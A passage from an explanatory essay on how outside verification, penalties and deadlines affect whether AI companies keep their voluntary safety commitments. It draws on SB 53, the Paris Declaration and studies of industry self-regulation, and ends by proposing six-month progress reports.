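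Outside checks and penalties are hard to study separately because the effect of each depends on the other. A company's expected cost of breaking a promise is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, so if either is zero, the expected cost is zero. SB 53 allows fines of $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The Paris Declaration has no penalties, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk bad publicity, and only if somebody found out.

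King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have pressure from regulators or campaign groups, clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care later moved in this direction by adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This is evidence that outside criticism can change a voluntary scheme, but it does not show that the change reduced pollution. King cautioned in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that "we don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

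There is less evidence on deadlines. The Seoul deadline made it easy to see which companies had published nothing, but it didn't get all of them to publish. Legal deadlines may work better. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Four of the five were the top performers in the institute's index, so they may already have been more willing.

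The White House scores have the same problem. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join. Nobody has randomly assigned AI companies to different rules, and no study has followed similar companies with and without outside checks. The case for verification and penalties therefore rests mainly on evidence from older industries and on a plausible account of companies' incentives.

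Governments could still design the next set of commitments so that researchers can check them. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done. The nine companies that signed the Paris Declaration would then report by 9 May 2027. Each could say whether it has a duty officer, which governments that officer may call, and how long it took to get an answer to its last test alert.
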